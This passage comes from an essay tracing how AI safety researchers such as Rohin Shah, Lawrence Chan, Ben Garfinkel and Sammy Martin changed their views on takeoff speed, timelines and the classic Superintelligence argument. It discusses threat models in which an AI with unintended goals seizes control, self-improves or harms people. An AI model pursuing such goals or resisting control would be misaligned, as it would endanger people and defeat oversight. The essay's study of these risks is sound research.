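Shah does not say in the 2019 interview what he believed when he entered the field. The interviewers asked what evidence might change his mind, but not whether he had ever accepted the arguments he now doubted. His comment on Adamczewski's essay also gives only his view at the time. The simplest reading is that he was a newcomer with different reasons, since he joined after the older argument was well known and everything he says in these texts leans against it. But a student who found *Superintelligence* convincing in 2015 and had changed his mind by 2019 could have said the same things.

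His later interviews show smaller changes. In 2021 he said in the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* that he had spent much of the past year thinking about *inner alignment*, the problem that training may produce a system whose goal differs from the one its designers trained it on. He disliked how a well-known 2019 paper had framed the problem, but thought the problem was real and important. He had already accepted the paper's reasons for worry when he discussed it in August 2019, so he seems to have given an old concern more weight.

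Filan doubted that such developments amount to new reasons. In his interview with Grace, he complained about people who say that everybody has totally changed their mind about how AI poses a risk. He thought some people had, including himself on some points. But in his view, designers have failed to give an agent the motives they wanted whether they write down the wrong goal or training produces one. Grace agreed that these were slightly different versions of a similar problem. On this view, Shah's growing interest in inner alignment brought him closer to a worry that Bostrom and Yudkowsky already had.

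In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, the hosts placed Shah somewhere in the middle. He was troubled by how things could go wrong but had not found very strong reasons to expect a terrible outcome. This is close to what he had said in 2019. His recorded views are fairly stable from then on, and if he ever moved away from the older argument, he did so before this record begins.

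### Chan's change of mind

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who began his PhD in the autumn of 2018, says outright that he changed his mind. His *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* starts from that autumn, so it dates from about the spring of 2024. He writes that he used to believe in MIRI's 2018 picture of general AI, and that he has since moved towards expecting it to arrive earlier, require fewer insights and take off more slowly.

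He recalls that in 2018 he would have given less than a 30% chance to a four-year period in which the economy doubled, which is Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. He writes that he "would've assigned" this number, so it is a retrospective estimate rather than a forecast he wrote down at the time. Someone could also give a low figure either because they expected growth to jump straight to a higher rate or because they expected AI to kill everyone before the economy had changed much, as Yudkowsky did in 2021.

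Chan says he expected a jump because he thought general AI needed many key insights about intelligence, so it seemed far away but likely to arrive suddenly once the last ones were in place. His picture of such a system came largely from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which search explicitly through possible moves. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, made him less certain because it combined a standard training method with large networks and used no clever techniques.

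Chan had come across the *scaling hypothesis*, the idea that larger models trained on more data will keep improving until they behave intelligently, but he did not believe it until OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model, in 2019. If scaling works and AI needs few new insights, there is less reason to expect a single missing insight to transform it overnight. Chan now expects somewhat incremental, though not particularly smooth, progress, with AI creating much more value before it becomes transformative. He also expects human-level AI sooner. His median estimate used to be 2050–60, and he now thinks it will probably arrive by 2035.

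Chan writes that he changed his view of takeoff "substantially" because of how the world had turned out. By 2024 the economy had not doubled in four years, so he could not yet have tested his earlier forecast directly, and his evidence must have been the progress of AI itself. He gives no new probability for a four-year doubling, so the size of the change is unclear.

His estimate of the risk fell as well, especially the risk that an AI would directly kill everyone. He had become more confident that many people would be reasonable, partly because the number of full-time safety researchers had grown from perhaps 20 to between 300 and 1,000. He also thought that governments might slow AI down substantially, and that improvised safety methods might work better on powerful systems than he had expected. He does not list slower takeoff among the main reasons for the change.

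Chan had come to think that misuse was a bigger danger than he had believed, largely because a slower takeoff leaves more time for people to misuse powerful AI. He also became less sure what a single probability of doom means. In 2018 he had imagined either instant defeat or utopia, but he now saw many outcomes in between. His view of takeoff and his estimate of the total risk changed over the same years, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

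Chan was recalling his views more than five years later, so his account is weaker evidence about 2018 than Grace's early posts are about her views at the time. It is more credible than a general claim to have changed his mind, because he names the systems that changed it, admits that he had resisted the scaling hypothesis after hearing of it, and describes some of his old work as basically useless. He also reports a large change, whereas people tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were. But he was copying another researcher's format for describing changes of view, and that format encourages writers to look for contrasts.

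A commenter said that Chan's changes of mind over the previous five to ten years closely matched those of the average person working on existential risk reduction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The reply was that this seemed correct, at least in direction. If so, many other people changed their minds too, though the commenter cited no survey. But these people move in overlapping circles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

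The dates also limit how much of the shift Chan's case can explain. Ngo described it in January 2019, before GPT-2 appeared, and Adamczewski had written his essay by February. By his own account, Chan was then a newcomer who still held the older view.

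## Ben Garfinkel and the dispute over what had been given up

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, was behind many of the ideas in Adamczewski's essay. When he tried to explain the shift, he was thinking mostly of readers like Lawrence Chan, who had believed the older arguments but had not written any of them.

Around 2018 Garfinkel gave a talk called "How sure are we about this AI stuff?" at a conference for effective altruists, a movement that looks for the best ways of doing good and had made AI risk one of its main causes. People later pointed to the talk when critics said the movement accepted arguments about AI risk too readily. 80,000 Hours (2020) released a long interview with him that July, and noted in its introduction that arguments for working on AI had prompted millions of dollars in donations and many career changes. He had first recorded the interview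 about nine months earlier and later re-recorded parts, so much of it reflects his views in late 2019.

On 13 July 2020, Garfinkel invited questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post titled *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. He wrote there that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still regarded AI safety and AI governance as high priorities.

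### How far Garfinkel's own view moved

In the question session, Garfinkel put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at between 0.1% and 1%. A commenter remembered him saying in the interview that his estimate had fallen by an order of magnitude, and inferred that it had earlier been 1–10%. Garfinkel did not correct this. But the earlier figure relies at best on memory, and elsewhere in the session he said he was "a bit fuzzy" about what he had believed a few years before.

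Garfinkel did not dispute the orthogonality thesis or *instrumental convergence*, the claim that AIs with very different goals would have similar reasons to seek power and resources. He objected that many writers had treated these two claims from the older case as nearly enough to show that the risk was high.

Garfinkel doubted the step from there to catastrophe. He argued that an AI's goals and abilities take shape together during training. If developers trained a house-cleaning robot only to minimise dust, it would misbehave long before it could take over the world, and probably before it could use a doorknob. For humanity to destroy itself by accident, a training method that looked promising would have to produce murderous systems, and people would have to miss the fault until such a system existed. He thought both unlikely. The second judgement depended on his expectation that progress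 would be gradual, with countless training runs over several years instead of one decisive run.

A commenter replied that this link between goals and abilities could be bad news, because developers might know exactly which goals they wanted but have a training process that could only produce others. Garfinkel accepted the point but was not too worried. He thought developers would need better ways of teaching goals for most useful applications anyway, and that no sane person would deploy a powerful system whose goals were obviously wrong.

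### Whether the case against a jump could have come earlier

Wei Dai took one of Garfinkel's slides to mean that nobody had noticed the flaws in the classic arguments until recently. Dai objected and linked to four of his own earlier criticisms. He was pessimistic about AI, but mostly for reasons that the classic arguments did not capture. Garfinkel replied that he had not meant to suggest the flaws had gone unnoticed, and that Hanson and Grace had written good critiques more than a decade before.

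He thought many people in the community, himself included, had become more sceptical over the previous two or three years, at least partly because of new criticisms or better versions of old ones. Christiano's 2018 essay against a fast takeoff seemed quite influential to him, but he saw no "clear reason this post couldn't have been written in the mid-2000s".

Grace's early posts largely support him, since they contain much the same reply to the argument from self-improvement. Other parts of the essay would have been weaker at the time. For instance, Christiano argued that AI had depended relatively little on key insights, and much of the best evidence for this came from the learning systems of the 2010s.

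The early posts are also a problem for any explanation that relies on the essay's arguments alone. If a good argument against a jump was already public in about 2009 and persuaded few people, something else must have been different in 2018, such as the author's standing, the clarity of the writing or the audience. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, published on 24 February 2018, the same day as Christiano's "Takeoff speeds", Grace (2018) called the debate disappointing "in terms of anyone changing anyone else's mind". She wrote that much of the evidence seemed to be in personal conversations, and she had begun to collect it in writing. Her remark suggests that the public arguments had persuaded few people by then.

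### Garfinkel's explanations

A participant named Halstead asked whether the community had been too confident about AI, had failed to examine the arguments, or had deferred too much. Garfinkel felt that something had gone wrong in how the community formed its beliefs, but he was not sure what.

Garfinkel remembered a strong feeling, a few years earlier, that AI was by far the most urgent problem for anyone concerned with the long-term future. People thought the risk was very high and that general AI would probably come soon and suddenly. Some wondered whether to encourage students to start machine learning PhDs, because they might graduate too late. Every existing criticism of the classic arguments seemed weak. He warned that he might be exaggerating and that his experience might be unrepresentative. But he was fairly confident that over the previous three years people had, on average, come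 to believe less in discontinuous progress and very short timelines, and to worry about a wider range of problems.

New evidence could have caused the shift, but Garfinkel doubted that it was the whole explanation. The arguments for continuous progress were old, and machine learning had largely displaced earlier approaches to AI by the time *Superintelligence* came out. He also saw little new evidence that general AI was far off, apart from the fact that it had still not arrived.

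He thought people should have put more effort into criticising the classic arguments in the years just after the book, and into restating them in terms of machine learning. He also thought people had deferred too much. He credited Asya (apparently Asya Bergal, who had interviewed Shah for AI Impacts) with the point that people had often underestimated how uncertain, and how optimistic, the community's prominent members were. Many people with less gloomy views had also joined the community, though he did not consider this a very fundamental explanation.

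When people defer to respected researchers but misjudge what those researchers believe, their views can shift a lot without the researchers changing their minds. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 10%, but a reader thinks the researcher's figure is 50% and adopts it. When the researcher publishes the real figure, the reader drops to 10% without being swayed by any argument about AI.

Garfinkel qualified his argument by saying that if the community's newer views were the mistaken ones, something had still gone wrong, only more recently. He added that the community might have used its money and attention well regardless, because so few people were working on AI safety in 2017. Another commenter wanted to start from these decisions about money and attention, arguing that average opinion is hard to influence, whereas people can trace a bad grant or career change back to the process that led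 to it. The commenter guessed that the movement had grown chaotically and that no individual was responsible for this.

### Different memories of the same years

The longest reply came from someone who had apparently worked with Garfinkel at the Future of Humanity Institute, and whose experience did not match most of Garfinkel's description. This colleague had begun following the subject closely in mid-2016 and thought the main positions of 2020 were already recognisable then. The only remark about PhDs and timelines the colleague could recall was a joke by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that there *would* be time to finish a PhD. Most people the colleague knew who had a considered view in 2017 still held roughly the same one.

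The colleague did remember a change, but an earlier one. By the colleague's account, people at key organisations were already talking in the summer of 2017, more than six months before "Takeoff speeds", about how something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk". If the memory is accurate, Christiano's essay could have spread or strengthened the newer view, but not started the shift. The colleague also pointed to a post from that summer in which Daniel Dewey explained his reservations about some of MIRI's research. The post is better evidence than a memory because it has a date, but Dewey could have doubted that research without doubting a fast takeoff.

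The colleague thought the main cause was an influx of younger people, many with a background in machine learning, who tended to agree with Christiano more than with MIRI. The colleague named Shah, Gleave and Garfinkel as examples.

Shah replied that his experience was closer to Garfinkel's, and that none of the three fitted the description. He had been a doctoral student in programming languages, Gleave had worked on distributed systems, and Garfinkel was in international relations. Shah suspected that they had all chosen to work with machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. The colleague accepted the correction. If Shah is right, their opinions did not come from their training, and he already disagreed with MIRI when he chose his direction in AI safety. This makes it somewhat more likely that he was a newcomer with different reasons rather than a convert, though here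 too the disagreement may have been about research methods, not takeoff.

Shah had also heard the worry about finishing a PhD in time, and wondered whether it was more common around San Francisco than in Europe. Such local differences could explain part of the conflict between the two accounts. The accounts also cover different people. The colleague was mostly describing people who had thought the questions through by 2017, and such people have more reason to keep their views. Garfinkel was describing average opinion, which includes everyone who had picked up a view from others.

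They agreed about deference. In 2016 and 2017 the colleague had seen people work hard to interpret brief, cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand. People were anxious for a time because "people at OpenAI had short timelines", although it was unclear who at OpenAI had them or how short they were. People can drop beliefs acquired this way as quickly as they adopted them.

### Which core argument had researchers dropped?

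In early 2020, a few months before Garfinkel's session, participants in an online discussion tried to establish what researchers had actually stopped believing. They were discussing a selection effect in which people who find the first arguments for AI risk unconvincing stop reading, so those who know the arguments best are mostly believers.

One commenter knew the arguments, still doubted the main ones, and did not think this was unusual. The commenter claimed that most people at the Future of Humanity Institute had been fairly optimistic even around the time *Superintelligence* appeared, citing an image from that period. The commenter also had the impression that researchers had since become more optimistic as more of them accepted a continuous takeoff. If the claim about the institute is right, Bostrom's colleagues were less alarmed than many of his readers supposed, which supports the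 idea of misperception.

A participant called Ofer, who apparently also questioned Garfinkel that July, asked whether any core argument in the book was no longer widely accepted among AI safety researchers. Ofer asked, for example, whether instrumental convergence or Goodhart's law failed to apply to modern reinforcement learning. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimise for it.

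The commenter said that many researchers they had talked to were suspicious of the idea that a single project would leap ahead and become superintelligent before any other team came close. A number of people also doubted that AI development would be discontinuous, though some still thought a fast takeoff likely.

Ofer did not remember the book relying on either idea, and recalled Bostrom arguing that progress would be extremely fast once AI could do everything humans can. The commenter replied that Bostrom had given one chapter to multipolar outcomes and the rest to outcomes with a single winner. Both admitted that they had read the book, or in Ofer's case listened to it, a while ago. Adamczewski had called the discontinuity crucial to the book's conclusion a year earlier, so careful readers disagreed about which of its arguments were central.

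Ofer then asked why instrumental convergence or Goodhart's law should depend on a single winner. The commenter answered that those claims don't depend on one, but that Bostrom's reason for solving everything in advance does, because a project that gains control of the world leaves nobody a second chance. Bostrom compares humanity to children playing with a bomb. The commenter suggested that in a gradual version, the children would receive increasingly powerful firecrackers and see what they could do.

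Someone else asked what would happen when the children discovered recursive self-improvement. The commenter pointed out that technology has helped people build better technology for thousands of years, and said this process could gradually become more local until it took place inside one system, with warnings along the way. The questioner found this helpful but doubted that people would agree on how to respond to the warnings, and imagined a long standoff like the Cold War as the best case.

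Later the commenter added two more ideas that people had begun to reject or question: that an advanced AI would act as if it were maximising some quantity, and that its first priority would be to increase its own intelligence. When another participant asked for examples, the commenter cited, for the second idea, a 2014 post in which Christiano argued that researchers would solve stable self-improvement as a special case of reasoning under uncertainty. But the commenter then explained that the point had been about whether people could usefully work on a problem yet, which is a separate question from whether the problem is real in theory.

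By the end, the commenter had named four ideas, and had said of self-improvement only that it was no longer a research priority. Nobody had claimed that researchers rejected instrumental convergence or Goodhart's law. The evidence was mostly the commenter's impression from conversations and a few published critiques.

The commenter also came to regret using the word "optimism", which referred only to the traditional sources of risk. The commenter was still pessimistic in one sense, expecting future civilisation to end up by default with quite different values, mainly through gradual drift and competition. The commenter therefore did not belong among the researchers who had stopped worrying.

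### Martin's case that most of the argument survived

Sammy Martin, an AI researcher, took a third position in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, which he had published by March 2020. He was answering the philosopher Will MacAskill, who had said in an interview that many of the most prominent people were "no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments". MacAskill thought the new arguments shared little with the old ones except their conclusion. Martin replied that basic assumptions had not changed and people had only become less confident of a discontinuity.

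Both sides assume that progress will be very fast once AI reaches the human level. Martin quotes an 80,000 Hours interview in which Christiano said that people working on alignment roughly agree about this and mainly disagree about what happens beforehand. Martin illustrates the point by adding a curve to a diagram from *Superintelligence*. In Bostrom's version, progress is fairly steady until AI matches humans, then speeds up abruptly, and speeds up again when AI does most of the work of improving itself. In Martin's version, the acceleration starts earlier, because an AI that is slightly useful for research already speeds it up slightly. Both curves are about equally steep at the top, and the gradual curve reaches the top sooner if AI research is equally difficult in both cases.

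They differ on one premise, that self-improvement takes off only above a threshold, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reaction. Martin thinks this premise needs its own argument. He says a technology can jump ahead because few people are working on it, as with the Wright brothers' aeroplane, or because it does nothing until every part is in place, as with nuclear weapons. He thinks AI is too valuable to be neglected, so a jump would depend on whether intelligence also works only once every part is in place. He found that hard to judge without knowing how general AI will work.

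Martin also quotes a reply by Yudkowsky to the AI researcher François Chollet, which Yudkowsky dates to nineteen years after 1998, or 2017. In it, Yudkowsky calls recursive self-improvement "only one input" into how quickly capability grows, and mentions that Go programs had recently made rapid progress without it. So by 2017 he had publicly made at least part of the adjustment that he described to Ngo from memory in 2021.

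Martin has a good case that the arguments are continuous, but the number of premises they share is a poor measure of how much a reader's confidence should change. Suppose an argument needs four independent premises, and a reader gives three of them a probability of 90% each and the fourth 80%. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 58%. If the fourth premise falls to 10%, the conclusion falls to about 7%. The reader still accepts three of the four premises but, unless another argument takes this one's place, has lost most of the reason to believe the conclusion.

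The disputed premise also affects which research is worth doing. Martin points out that if takeoff were continuous, even a very fast one, people could use groups of slightly weaker AIs to supervise a stronger one. He says this would probably fail if capabilities jumped. A commenter on his essay thought this made it extremely important for decisions whether there would be a discontinuity. Someone who gave up only this premise could therefore have good reason to change research projects.

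In July, Martin asked Garfinkel whether the old arguments had a correct "intuitive core". Garfinkel thought they did, and that "What failure looks like" shared it. The core was that people cannot stop AI systems from doing harm if the systems are more powerful than people and have different goals, and that small but important differences in goals might be hard to rule out. It did not include an expectation of very fast progress. Garfinkel was unsure whether anyone could turn the intuition into a rigorous argument that worked.

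He also disagreed with Martin about one premise. Martin thought any argument about AI risk had to assume that progress eventually becomes fast, whereas Garfinkel said that whether growth would eventually speed up was an open question in economics. He added that if growth was unlikely to rise in a sudden, extreme and localised way, the classic arguments contained a mistaken premise and not merely an incomplete one. He was questioning something that the main writers in the debate, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano, all expected, which was much faster growth.

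### Authors, researchers and everyone else

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five authors write for 500 readers. Two of the authors expect a jump, three do not, and none ever changes their mind. In 2015 the best-known book is by an author who expects a jump, and 400 readers agree with it. By 2019 one of the three who don't expect a jump has published a clear essay, and 250 of those 400 readers now agree with the essay instead. Interviews with the five authors would find no change of mind, but a survey that followed the readers would find that half of the 500 had switched sides. Something similar happened with Christiano's 2018 essay, which persuaded some readers of a view he had held since at least 2014.

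By 2020, most of the established safety researchers Garfinkel had spoken to disagreed little with his criticisms. They seemed to rely more on "What failure looks like" or on arguments about training that produces unintended goals. He thought the classic ways of thinking were now more prominent outside this group, where they influenced decisions about careers and priorities, though he acknowledged that the researchers he knew were not a random sample. If he was right, a donor or student who had started from *Superintelligence* could still have been acting on an argument that many researchers no longer relied on.

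People's choice of work is an unreliable sign of whether they expect powerful AI to emerge suddenly. One commenter guessed that if everyone's confidence in sudden emergence tripled, about 90% of people should carry on with the same work. The commenter's own project would have stayed the same even if that confidence had fallen by two-thirds. Garfinkel expected a larger effect because he regarded sudden emergence as one of the most important points of disagreement about the level of risk, but he had no detailed picture of how people would change what they did.
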